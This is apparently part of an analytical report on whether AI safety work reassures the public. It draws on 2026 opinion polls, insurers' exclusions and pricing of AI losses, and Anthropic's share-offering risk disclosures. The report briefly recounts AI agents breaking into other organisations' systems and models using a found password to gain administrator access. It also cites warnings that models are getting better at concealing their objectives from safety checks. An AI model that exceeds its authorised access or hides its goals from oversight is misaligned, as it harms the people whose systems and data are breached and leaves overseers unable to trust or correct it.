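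AP-NORC finished its interviews on 28 September, the day before the accord was signed. Quinnipiac released its results on 30 September, too soon for the accord to have had much influence on them. Both polls therefore measured opinion after the break-ins but before the accord could have done much to reassure people. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from its March poll. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in early October, after the signing, found that 62% thought AI could get out of control, about the same as in August 2025.

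AP-NORC's figure on the pace of AI also looks stable beside an earlier one from Pew Research Center. Pew's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reported 63% giving that answer in February. But Pew recorded 16% as "not sure", while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose an answer. Excluding the people who were unsure raises Pew's figure to 75%, and the apparent stability becomes a drop of about ten points. YouGov (2026) reported 71% in early May. Together, the three published figures appear to show alarm growing in the spring and fading by the autumn, but the pollsters may simply have asked in different ways.

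The party figures also come from different pollsters asking different questions, though they are more suggestive. At the start of June, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC's figures for September were 76% and 54%. If the change is real, the gap between the parties grew from 5 to 22 points while Trump was publicly opposing a slowdown. YouGov or AP-NORC would have to repeat its own question to confirm this.

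Navigator Research's poll of 1–5 October, which began two days after the accord, shows the clearest movement towards calm. In that poll, 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably, compared with 42% and 51% in September. Among Republicans, net favourability rose from −1 to +15.

Of all these polls, this one provides the strongest evidence that the accord reassured people, but that evidence is weak. In the same poll, 59% said they had heard little or nothing about the events of that day. Republicans' net favourability had also been +17 in December 2025, so the October result may only reflect a recovery from a bad September. The rise was much larger among Republicans than in the country as a whole, which would be expected if they were following Trump, who had spent the week praising the technology. People can also like AI and still think it dangerous, as 75% of Navigator's respondents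 were concerned about criminals and other bad actors using it for purposes such as cyberattacks.

Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) reports that 33% of Americans had confidence in tech leaders in November, a lower share than for the other groups Pew asked about.

### What stability can mean

A flat result is informative only if the question could have detected a change. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interviewed mostly the same people twice, in February and March 2026 and in June and July. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a difference that chance could easily explain. But opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. Americans could evidently change their minds about AI within four months, and a survey of about 1,300 people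 was large enough to detect it.

The second round ended on 19 July, before most of the companies' disclosures, so it does not measure how people reacted to them. The best evidence of that reaction is still the stability of the Quinnipiac and Reuters/Ipsos results, which has several possible explanations.

People may have missed the news that some AI agents had got out of control. Navigator found that 83% of Americans were hearing something about AI, but they could have been hearing about jobs or data centres. Others may have felt that the news confirmed what they already believed. Someone who told Reuters/Ipsos in August 2025 that AI could get out of control had no reason to change their answer. The answer options may also be too coarse to show a change, since a person whose estimate of the danger rises from 2% to 10% might choose "somewhat concerned" both times.

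It is also possible that the break-ins frightened people and the companies' responses calmed them by the same amount. The total would then stay flat despite real reassurance, just as Pew's 59% hid the movements of the two parties. The accord cannot have offset the fear in the Quinnipiac poll, but the training pauses that companies announced over the summer could have.

Because of this possibility, the formula for unwarranted reassurance can count reassurance that did not occur. Suppose a voter puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% both before and after the summer, while the new evidence raises the supported figure from 3% to 5%. The formula gives (3 − 3) − (3 − 5), or two percentage points, although the voter's perceived risk has not fallen. The voter may simply not have followed the news. Since unwarranted reassurance is by definition part of a fall, the analyst should count those two points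 only with evidence that the voter would have become more worried if nothing had calmed them. A before-and-after poll cannot supply that evidence, because everyone in it lived through both the break-ins and the companies' responses, but a survey experiment can do so by showing the responses to only some participants.

### Is the public reassured at all?

Taken at face value, the polls show a worried public. Besides the 73% who were concerned about human survival, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted to require independent safety standards even if these slowed development. Given a choice of policies for AI companies, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In mid-September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that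 most Americans feared AI models would act on their own to harm people.

Few people seem to believe that AI companies have good intentions. In Morning Consult's May survey, 13% agreed that AI companies were "sincerely interested in limiting the potential harms of their products", and 33% agreed that the companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns. The rest did not necessarily disagree, because people may select only the statements that strike them most. Still, if safety work had widely reassured the public, more than 13% would probably have called the companies sincere.

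Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, by contrast, reports that the share of people who say AI makes them feel worried has fallen over three years, though it is still about four in ten. When the foundation's pollster asked voters whether economic disruption or AI escaping human control worried them more, they leaned towards economic disruption. Optimism was highest among the people who used AI most, so growing use, rather than company safety work, could explain some of the decline in worry.

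A more general objection is that it takes no commitment to tell a pollster that AI threatens human survival, and people who say so may still use chatbots. On this view, behaviour is a better guide to belief, and widespread use of AI suggests that people are not very worried. Navigator found that 56% of Americans used AI every week in October 2026, up seven points since December, and that 35% of people with an unfavourable view of AI also used it. The trend is less clear in Annenberg's surveys, where the share of respondents who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21% between the two rounds. Over a longer period, though, Laughlin reports that chatbot use rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026.

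Using a chatbot is weak evidence that someone feels safe from an AI catastrophe, because a catastrophe would affect non-users too and giving up the chatbot would not protect them. Use would be better evidence of how people feel about a personal risk, such as a chatbot leaking private information, because worried people could protect themselves by stopping. Annenberg's results fit this argument. Heavy users were less likely than non-users to expect AI to have a negative effect on the country (29% compared with 54%), but 63% of them still thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 71% of non-users.

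Voting would be a better test, because a voter who puts AI safety first has to give up something else. Before the November elections, Johnson (2026) argued in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that distrust of AI companies' leaders might affect how people voted. The opinion surveys suggest that AI was not yet a settled political issue. In Navigator's October poll, 44% of respondents trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 26% on jobs and the economy and 20% on immigration. The Los Angeles Times reports that data centres were prominent in the major races where AI was an issue, but voters can oppose data centres because of electricity bills or noise rather than AI safety.

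The objection has some force. The 73% who are concerned about survival may include many people who would not change their vote over it. Their worry would then be shallow, but that would not show that anyone had reassured them. Worried people may also do nothing because they think nothing is likely to help. Theusch, the truck driver who brought up *The Terminator*, said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". To distinguish resignation from reassurance, pollsters would have to ask people who take no action how likely they think a catastrophe is and whether they believe voting or protesting could make it less likely. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely and sees no way to reduce the risk has not been reassured, even if they often use a chatbot.

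## Insurers' exclusions of AI losses in 2026

In 2026 many American insurers asked state regulators to let them stop covering losses caused by AI. Unlike people answering an opinion poll, insurers may lose money if they misjudge a risk. The exclusions are a precaution, so insurers seem to have become more worried about AI while AI companies were expanding their safety work. But most of the losses insurers wanted to exclude were far smaller than a catastrophe.

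### How insurers price a risk

An insurer first estimates how often its customers will claim (frequency) and how much each claim will cost (severity). If 2% of customers claim each year and the average claim is $100,000, the insurer needs $2,000 from each customer to pay the claims. It adds something for expenses, profit and the chance that its estimates are wrong, and the total is the premium.

An insurer has to consider whether claims will arrive together. If it has 1,000 customers, each with a 2% chance of a $100,000 claim in a given year, and their claims are unrelated, it can expect about 20 claims a year and will very rarely see more than 35. If all 1,000 customers instead use the same AI model, and the only danger is a fault that harms them all at once, the average yearly cost is still $2 million. But the insurer then pays nothing in most years and $100 million in one year out of 50,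 which might bankrupt it. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon warning of a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

Finally, the price depends on what the insurer can verify. Eling, Jia and Wang point out in *Insights* that companies with riskier AI systems are more likely to want cover, and that insurers struggle to check whether a customer's controls work. If careful and careless companies pay the same premium, the careful ones may decide the cover is poor value and drop it. Customers may also take less care once they are insured.

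Most existing policies do not mention AI. If a policy covers injuries in general, the insurer may have to pay for one caused by AI even though it never considered AI when it set the premium. The industry calls this silent cover. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprinted *Wall Street Journal* report, cites Aon's estimate that over 90% of insured AI risk falls under silent cover. An insurer may provide silent cover without having thought about AI, so the cover is no evidence that anyone reassured it.

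Silent cover also leaves customers unsure whether they are insured. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Stewarts, uses the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as an example. A victim's cyber policy might well pay, because such policies usually cover unauthorised access whether the intruder is a person or a program. The company that ran the agents could find it harder to claim, since its professional liability policy would generally require someone to allege that the company itself had done something wrong.

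### Verisk's forms and Berkley's clause

Many American insurers use standard policy wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. ISO published its generative AI exclusions in July 2025, and insurers have been able to add them to policies since January 2026. Three of them apply to general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone, damages property or commits certain other wrongs, such as defamation.

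| Form | Losses excluded if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate cover for products and completed work |

All three exclusions are optional. The Big “I”, an association of insurance agents, reprints Verisk's definition of generative AI in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The definition covers any system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", including text, images and code. An exclusion can apply even if AI has only a slight link to the loss. Rosanes (2026) writes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a builder who used AI for a single cost estimate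 might lose cover for a later claim on that job.

The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a broader clause for its insurance for company directors, professionals and people who manage other people's money. It excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone. CSIS objects to the word "alleged", because a customer could lose its cover when an opponent merely mentions AI in a lawsuit. Carrier Management, a trade publication, reports that the clause also excludes claims about a customer's own AI policies and procedures, so a company gets no extra protection under the clause by writing a careful AI policy.

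### Filing an exclusion and using it

Insurers generally file new wording for their standard policies with each state's regulator before adding it. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites a 23 April report in *The Information* that state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests from large insurers' subsidiaries.

These numbers measure how many insurers have the option to exclude AI. AIG filed for the exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it. Its spokesman told *The Wall Street Journal* that AIG adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically, and that this is common in the industry. Some of the filings may therefore be routine and not reflect a new judgement about AI.

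Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, counted 4,078 filing records by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. An insurer that files one form in 40 states creates 40 records, and each record might apply to thousands of policies or to none. The headline of a later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), describes the records as policies ("CGL" is commercial general liability). The headline may be true, but the number of filings does not establish it.

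Verisk may not know how many policies contain the exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write them, told Carrier Management that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of the AI insurer Testudo, had predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately, but Testudo sells cover to the customers that such exclusions would leave unprotected. The broker Marsh has told insurers that it will advise clients to go elsewhere if they impose AI exclusions. Stewarts wrote in December that exclusions that would affect a victim like Hugging Face were not yet widespread in cyber policies.

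CSIS also overstates the retreat by calling a table from the Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry think tank, a picture of insurers' withdrawal. The table compares 14 AI dangers with eight types of policy, and CSIS bases its description on the 90 of 112 combinations that count as excluded. The Geneva Association adapted the table from work that Aon published in 2023, before Verisk's forms existed. Many of the gaps are also unremarkable, such as the lack of cover for patent infringement in insurance against employment disputes.

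To use exclusions as an indicator, an analyst would need to sample actual policies at each year's renewal and measure what share of them exclude AI losses and what share of premiums those policies represent.

### The insurability test

The Geneva Association assessed generative AI using a nine-criterion test that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982.

| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Problem with generative AI |
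|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance, in a predictable pattern | Without systematic checks on output, it is hard to tell whether failures are random |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer can afford the worst case | Bad code could disrupt many services at once |
| Average loss | A typical claim is moderate | Fines and false information can be very costly |
| Loss frequency | Enough claims to estimate a rate | Little data yet |
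| Information asymmetry | The customer does not know far more than the insurer | Insurers struggle to verify AI risks and controls |
| Premiums | The price covers the losses and customers can afford it | Uncertainty raises the price |
| Coverage limits | The maximum payout is high enough for customers | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover is consistent with society's values | AI can produce harmful or biased content |
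| Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover | Copyright and liability law are still changing |

CSIS reports the results inconsistently. Its summary says generative AI fails three insurability criteria and is under strain on five more, while its key judgments say it fails three, including loss frequency, and is at risk on the other six. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), the Geneva Association's own summary, names maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the criteria that stand out. Loss frequency is not among them, and according to the full report, claims should become frequent enough in the medium term. CSIS's detailed discussion lists the same three criteria as failures and reports a middle rating for five others and a good rating for one, so the mistake is probably in the key judgments.

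The Geneva Association calls the ratings "inherently subjective", so it matters little whether five or six criteria are under strain. The rating for information asymmetry matters more for reassurance. A safety framework could in principle help an insurer understand a developer's precautions, but the Geneva Association says that insurers have difficulty verifying developers' safety measures, which leaves them few ways of finding out whether a developer follows its framework. Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine adds in the same report that standards for judging a company's AI governance are still evolving.

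The test is also a poor guide to how insurers see catastrophic risk. The Geneva Association limited its report to risks that businesses face and left dangers to society for separate research. The report's examples of very large losses include failures in healthcare and finance but not the loss of control over an AI system.

### Specialist cover and its limits

While some insurers exclude AI losses, others cover them. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered a policy that pays up to $50 million when an AI model performs worse than an agreed standard. Armilla covers errors and false output up to $25 million, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) covers AI agents up to $50 million. In June 2026, the insurer CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its products.

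A business that uses someone else's model may still have trouble finding suitable cover. AXA XL's addition to its cyber policies, for example, covers only companies that develop or run their own generative models, so a small firm that uses ChatGPT would not qualify.

AI developers can't buy nearly as much insurance as they might need. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic has agreed to pay five times that amount to settle a single copyright case. Lewin-Smith says the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive's prices would be weak evidence of what outsiders think of the risk, unless it passed much of that risk on to other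 insurers.

Low limits may reflect inexperience rather than fear. The first cyber policies, in the late 1990s, had very low limits because insurers had so little experience of the losses. Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, argued in May 2026 that worries about whether AI can be insured would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to grow as it did for cyber insurance. If they are right, limits will rise as insurers collect data, and that rise would not be a sign of complacency.

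### What false assurance would look like

An insurer would be wrongly reassured if it offered better terms without better evidence. Suppose a hospital wants cover for an AI assistant, and the insurer takes 10% off the premium because the model's developer has published a safety framework. The insurer doesn't check whether the developer follows the framework, or whether the framework, which is about bioweapons and sabotage, has any bearing on wrong diagnoses. If the framework did turn out to lower the hospital's claims by 10%, the discount would have been correct, but the insurer had no grounds for it at the time.

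None of the known schemes clearly works this way. Their requirements mostly concern the customer or a particular AI system, not the developer's general safety framework.

| Insurer | What it uses to assess the risk | Main weakness as evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Expert review and the model's error rate | Accuracy is only one part of safety |
| AIUC | Certification under its AIUC-1 standard, with outside tests every three months | The standard is for agents' safety and reliability, not every danger from a frontier model |
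| Beazley | Customers' answers to questions about AI governance | Customers may describe controls that do not work |

Beazley's questionnaire gives customers the most opportunity to get a discount like the hospital's, because they could mention the developer's framework in their answers. To test whether this improves the terms, an analyst could ask brokers for quotes on two applications that differ only in whether they mention the framework. The analyst should also record what proof the insurer requests.

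Testudo planned to sell its policies without what Big "I" calls "invasive, time-consuming audits", but said it would not yet insure companies that develop or modify AI models. It may be able to set prices from the AI lawsuits it tracks, without relying on anyone's safety promises.

Experience with cyber insurance suggests that discounts for unverified safety measures could become common. In a 2025 study discussed by CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, while their security requirements remained shallow and inconsistently enforced. An AI insurer that saw a stricter rival losing business could likewise accept a safety framework at face value to attract customers. The discount would then reflect competition, even if nobody at the company had become less worried about the risk.

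Certification could lower a company's insurance premiums without reducing the harm its AI causes. In June 2026 Connecticut passed a law that lets the state license up to five independent organisations to verify AI systems, in a pilot starting in July 2027. A company that passes will be able to use the result as evidence if someone sues it. A bill in Ohio would go further and presume that a verified company is not liable unless the person suing meets a demanding standard of proof. An insurer might charge a verified company less because the company would lose fewer lawsuits. A regulator who took the lower premium as proof of safer AI would be wrongly reassured, even though the insurer had priced its own risk correctly.

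CSIS supports these schemes and suggests that California's insurance commissioner encourage lower premiums for certified systems. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, funded the CSIS paper. Gabriel Weil, a critic of the idea, argues that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, much as banks shopped around for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the state would license the verifiers and could ban them from owning shares in the companies they check. It adds that insurers would still have their own money at stake. These safeguards would reduce the conflict of interest, but developers could still favour lenient verifiers.

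*The Wall Street Journal* reports that insurers sell specialist cover to the major AI companies partly as a way to calm regulators and investors, since it shows that an outsider has assessed the risk and will bear some of it. Insurers often base these policies on simulated tests of how likely an AI system is to make errors, so the cover can be evidence about ordinary mistakes. But an insurer with a $50 million limit has little reason to investigate the risk of a $100 billion loss more thoroughly than the risk of a $50 million one, because it would pay the same for either.

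### Do the exclusions show alarm about catastrophe?

Insurers seem to be excluding AI losses because of ordinary lawsuits, although the exclusions might look like a professional warning of an AI catastrophe. Carrier Management cites a study by the broker Gallagher, based on Testudo's data, which found that American lawsuits involving generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Patent claims made up 11.9% of the cases, copyright claims 11.2%, and privacy and personal data claims 10.2%. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* also lists employment discrimination, consumer protection and investor disputes.

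The dates also don't fit a sudden fear of rogue agents after the Hugging Face break-in. ISO published its first generative AI exclusions a year before it. On 10 July 2026, before either Hugging Face or OpenAI had disclosed what happened, Verisk confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. Insurers could still have foreseen such incidents.

An insurer that uses only CG 40 48 still covers deaths and injuries caused by AI, so catastrophe is unlikely to be its main concern. Using CG 40 47, which excludes those injuries too, is weaker evidence that catastrophe is its main concern, because an insurer might want to avoid bodily injury claims after a lawsuit over a single death. Parents have already sued OpenAI over the suicide of a 16-year-old who had long conversations with ChatGPT.

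Exclusions can also be a step towards selling a new product. In a remark quoted by CSIS, Gretchen Hoff Varner, a lawyer who has advised insurers on AI exclusions, said that insurers had removed cyber losses from ordinary policies to create a separate type of cover, and were now doing the same with AI. Under this explanation, an insurer might exclude AI because it expects to make money from insuring it later.

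The best support for the alarmed reading of the exclusions is insurers' fear of many simultaneous claims. CSIS compares the danger to terrorism and nuclear accidents, for which governments have had to back private insurers. But a faulty model could cause thousands of claims for bad advice or lost business without killing anyone. Those claims would be catastrophic for the insurance industry, though the harm to everyone else might be limited to expense and inconvenience.

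### Why premiums barely register a catastrophe

Even an insurer that believed in a serious risk of catastrophe might charge almost the same premium as one that did not. To estimate what a possible loss will cost it each year, an insurer multiplies the chance of the loss by the loss or the policy limit, whichever is smaller:

expected cost to the insurer = probability × min(loss, policy limit)

Suppose an AI company has a policy with a $50 million limit. Each year there is a one-in-ten chance of an ordinary claim for $20 million, and a one-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe that causes $100 billion in damage.

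| Event | Yearly chance | Total loss | Insurer pays | Expected yearly cost to insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claim | 1 in 10 | $20 million | $20 million | $2 million |
| Catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | $50 million | $50,000 |

Ignoring expenses and profit, the possibility of catastrophe raises the premium from $2 million to $2.05 million, or 2.5%. A catastrophe ten times more destructive would raise it by the same amount. If the insurer had to pay for all the damage, the possibility of catastrophe would add $100 million a year to the premium.

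The effect of safety work would be just as hard to see. If a developer's framework persuaded the insurer that the chance of catastrophe was only one in 2,000, the premium would fall by $25,000, or about 1.2%. A small change in the expected cost of copyright claims could hide that drop, whether or not the insurer was right to be reassured.

The result depends on the policy. With a limit of $300 million, like OpenAI's reported cover, the same catastrophe would add $300,000, or 15% if ordinary claims stayed the same. An insurer might also charge extra for uncertainty, or worry that one event would trigger many policies at once. A thousand policies with a limit of $50 million each could cost it $50 billion. An exclusion would prevent that loss, so catastrophe may have influenced some exclusions even though it hardly affects the premium on a single policy.

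Removing the limit would not solve the problem, because no insurer can pay out more than it has. A disaster large enough to bankrupt the AI company could also bankrupt its insurer through claims on the insurer's life and property policies. Once an insurer is bankrupt, its owners lose no more money from further damage. This limit on owners' losses is also one reason why share prices, including Anthropic's after its share offering, may not reflect the risk of catastrophe.

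The price of a policy that covered only very large losses would be more useful. If an insurer agreed to pay the part of a loss between $1 billion and $2 billion, the one-in-1,000 catastrophe would cost it an average of $1 million a year, and halving the chance of that catastrophe would halve the cost. An analyst could then compare changes in the price with the evidence about the risk, as long as large lawsuits did not account for most of the price.

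A July 2026 report by AIUC, other insurance companies and researchers, including some from Anthropic and OpenAI, outlines a way to insure losses of this size. Private cover would pay roughly the first $500 million, and an industry fund would pay the next tens of billions. The plan follows the American system for nuclear accidents, in which the government backs both layers. Nuclear operators contribute to their shared fund only after an accident. If AI companies did the same, the fund could help compensate victims, but analysts would have no premium to observe beforehand.

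## Anthropic's share offering: existential warnings and a price above the range

Analysts can't observe the price of catastrophe insurance that nobody sells, but they can observe the price of Anthropic's shares, which have traded since November 2026. In its prospectus for potential investors, published on 26 October, Anthropic warned that AI could threaten humanity. On 18 November it sold the shares at a price above its planned range. Investors may have seen the warning and trusted the company to deal with the danger, but some dangers hardly affect a share price.

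### What Anthropic told investors

Risk factors, the warnings a company must give investors, fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warns in this section that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers build and run it without enough safeguards and oversight. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company acknowledges this concern exists even "within our organization".

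Anthropic also describes limits to its safety testing. Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives. The company's ability to measure alignment, meaning how well models pursue what their developers intend, "may decline as a result". The models also do a growing share of the company's research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning that the company may discover some abilities only after releasing a model.

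The prospectus describes past incidents as well as possible risks. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that four of Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. That is somewhat reassuring, but less so because Anthropic also expects its models to get better at hiding their goals.

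Anyone who had lowered their estimate of the risk because Anthropic tests its models now had a reason to raise it again.

### Why risk factors are so long

Shareholders who lose money can sue a company if its prospectus left out an important risk. If the company did warn them, it can reply that they bought the shares knowing about the risk. An unnecessary warning does the company little harm, so its lawyers have good reason to include every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that sprawling lists of risks are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

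The length of the list therefore reflects legal caution as well as danger. SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic in AI and sold its first shares in June, used 38 of more than 250 pages for its risk factors. Anthropic used about two and a half times as many pages, but that does not make its work two and a half times as dangerous. Mills compares word counts, which do not depend on layout. Anthropic's risk factors run to about 69,800 words, against 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. Quantinuum wrote more than three times as much as Meta, though few people fear that a quantum computer will wipe out humanity. Many of Anthropic's pages also cover ordinary business problems, such as its reliance on chips from Taiwan and its legal dispute with the Pentagon.

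The content of a warning is more useful than its length, though lawyers shape both. The State of AI predicted before the filing that Anthropic would translate the danger of extinction into regulation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, because securities law exists to warn people that they might lose money. The prediction was partly right. Anthropic named the threat to humanity outright, but when it warned that its models might develop too quickly for its safety measures, it listed only "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" and harm to its business as consequences.

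Listed companies must update their risk factors in their annual reports, so an analyst can compare Anthropic's wording from year to year. The company's approach to legal disclosure will probably change less than the technology does. If Anthropic dropped its warning about measuring alignment but published no better tests, investors would have less reason to worry but no new evidence of safety.

### Candid or evasive?

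Mills calls the prospectus "an unusually candid warning" and says no other company in modern history has gone to such existential extremes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger. In his reading, the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem. He thinks it wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and that it understated how much it would give up for safety.

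The two writers disagree partly because they judge the prospectus by different standards. Mills compares it with other companies' prospectuses, which do not usually discuss the end of humanity. Mowshowitz expects it to match what Anthropic says elsewhere and the size of the danger as he sees it.

Some evidence supports his view. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, but the warning to investors contains no figure. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic attributes the warning to researchers and policymakers. A reader could easily take it for other people's opinion, although Anthropic admits that some of its own staff share the concern. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), finds the document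 a little more extreme than most prospectuses but a fair example of the genre.

Even if Mowshowitz is right, an understated warning can make people more worried. An investor who had never thought about extinction might raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% after reading the prospectus. They would still be far less worried than Amodei, but the prospectus would not have reassured them.

### Two accounts of slowing down

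Anthropic warned investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company will give outside evaluators access regardless of what its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

On 19 November, the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised more broadly that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Hindustan Times quotes him as saying the company would not bend to business or political pressure.

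Both statements can be true, since a company can promise to slow down and also warn its shareholders that doing so may cost them money. But someone who heard only Amodei would expect Anthropic to wait as long as it took, while the prospectus alone would lead a reader to expect the company to worry about falling behind. Anthropic's safety framework offers limited support for the expectation that it would wait, because its firm commitments to delay depend on what rivals do. Amodei also left it to the company to decide when it has enough confidence.

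*Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post by Tech Trenches, argues that Anthropic similarly presented one delay to investors as a risk and then to everyone else as safety leadership. According to the post, Anthropic disclosed in its October prospectus that it had recently postponed pre-training a new model "for more than a month" to protect the model's weights from theft. The blogger believes this was the delay Amodei announced on 30 November. The descriptions are similar enough to make this plausible, but they do not prove that there was only one delay.

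### From the range to the first close

On 10 November Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 a share. It later charged $83, 6.4% above the top of the range. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at just over $97, about 17% above the offer price, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

*Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* (Katz, 2026) describes investors as embracing the company despite growing worries about an AI bubble. Bob O'Donnell, an analyst quoted by Stan, called the listing a critical step in "reassuring the market about the potential for AI". He was talking about the fear that AI companies will never earn enough to justify their prices. An investor can lose that fear and still think that AI is extremely dangerous.

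The dates also make it hard to use these prices to measure the effect of the warnings. Investors could already read the prospectus when Anthropic set the range, so the later rise to $83 and then $97 was not their first reaction to it. A comparison with earlier valuations depends on the starting date. Financial Express' *Anthropic’s blockbuster IPO* gives a valuation of $965 billion in May, talk of about $2 trillion in early October, and roughly $1.5 trillion at the offer price. An analyst could cite the 55% rise since May as evidence of reassurance, or the 25% fall since early October as evidence of alarm. Yeni Şafak put the valuation at roughly $1.5 trillion when the prospectus came out and linked the earlier fall to slower growth, so the warnings probably did not cause that fall.

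### Why extinction may not lower a share price

Suppose a buyer expects an Anthropic share to be worth $83 in a year if nothing goes badly wrong. The buyer could instead hold cash. For simplicity, suppose cash earns no interest and the buyer cares only about the average result.

If there were also a 10% chance that AI kills everyone during the year, the buyer would still pay $83, because in that case cash would be as worthless to them as the share. If there were instead a 10% chance that regulators shut Anthropic down, the buyer would pay only 90% of $83, or $74.70, because a shutdown would make the share worthless but not the cash.

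| What has a 10% chance of happening | Value of the share afterwards | Value of $83 in cash afterwards | Most the buyer would pay for the share now |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | $0 | $0 | $83.00 |
| Regulators shut the company down | $0 | $83 | $74.70 |
| A lawsuit halves the company's value | $41.50 | $83 | $78.85 |

If c is the chance of extinction, r the chance of a shutdown if everyone survives, V the value of the share if neither happens, and P its price, the buyer is indifferent between the share and the cash when

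(1 − c) × (1 − r) × V = (1 − c) × P

The chance of extinction cancels out, leaving P = (1 − r) × V. The same reasoning applies if the buyer would otherwise buy another company's shares, because extinction would make those worthless too. Mowshowitz makes this point about Anthropic's own debt, writing that if AI kills everyone, "the stock and the bond perform identically".

In this example, if investors stopped expecting a 10% chance of a shutdown, they would raise the price from $74.70, which is inside Anthropic's original range, to $83. The price would not change if they stopped expecting a 10% chance of extinction, so a high price is compatible with almost any belief about extinction.

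The model leaves out some ways catastrophic risk could affect the price. People who expect the world to end may spend their money now instead of investing it, which would lower the prices of many assets and push up interest rates. Many catastrophes would also leave most investors alive. If a terrorist used Claude to build a biological weapon that killed thousands of people, Anthropic might face ruinous lawsuits while most other companies survived. But a 1% chance of such an event, even if it made the shares worthless, would lower an $83 price by only 83 cents, about one-seventeenth of the first day's rise of about $14.

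The price can even rise as investors become more frightened, because the developments that make AI dangerous may also make it profitable. Suppose a share will be worth $50 if extremely powerful AI never arrives and $200 if it arrives and goes well. Suppose also that if it arrives, there is an even chance that it kills everyone. The buyer considers only the futures in which someone is left to own the share.

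| Chance that powerful AI arrives | Chance of extinction | Average value of the share if the buyer survives |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | $76 |
| 60% | 30% | $114 |

In the first row, for example, a 70% chance of $50 and a 15% chance of $200 have a combined expected value of $65, and dividing by the 85% chance of survival gives $76. When the buyer doubles their estimate of the chance of extinction, the share becomes worth about 50% more to them.

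### What else moved the price

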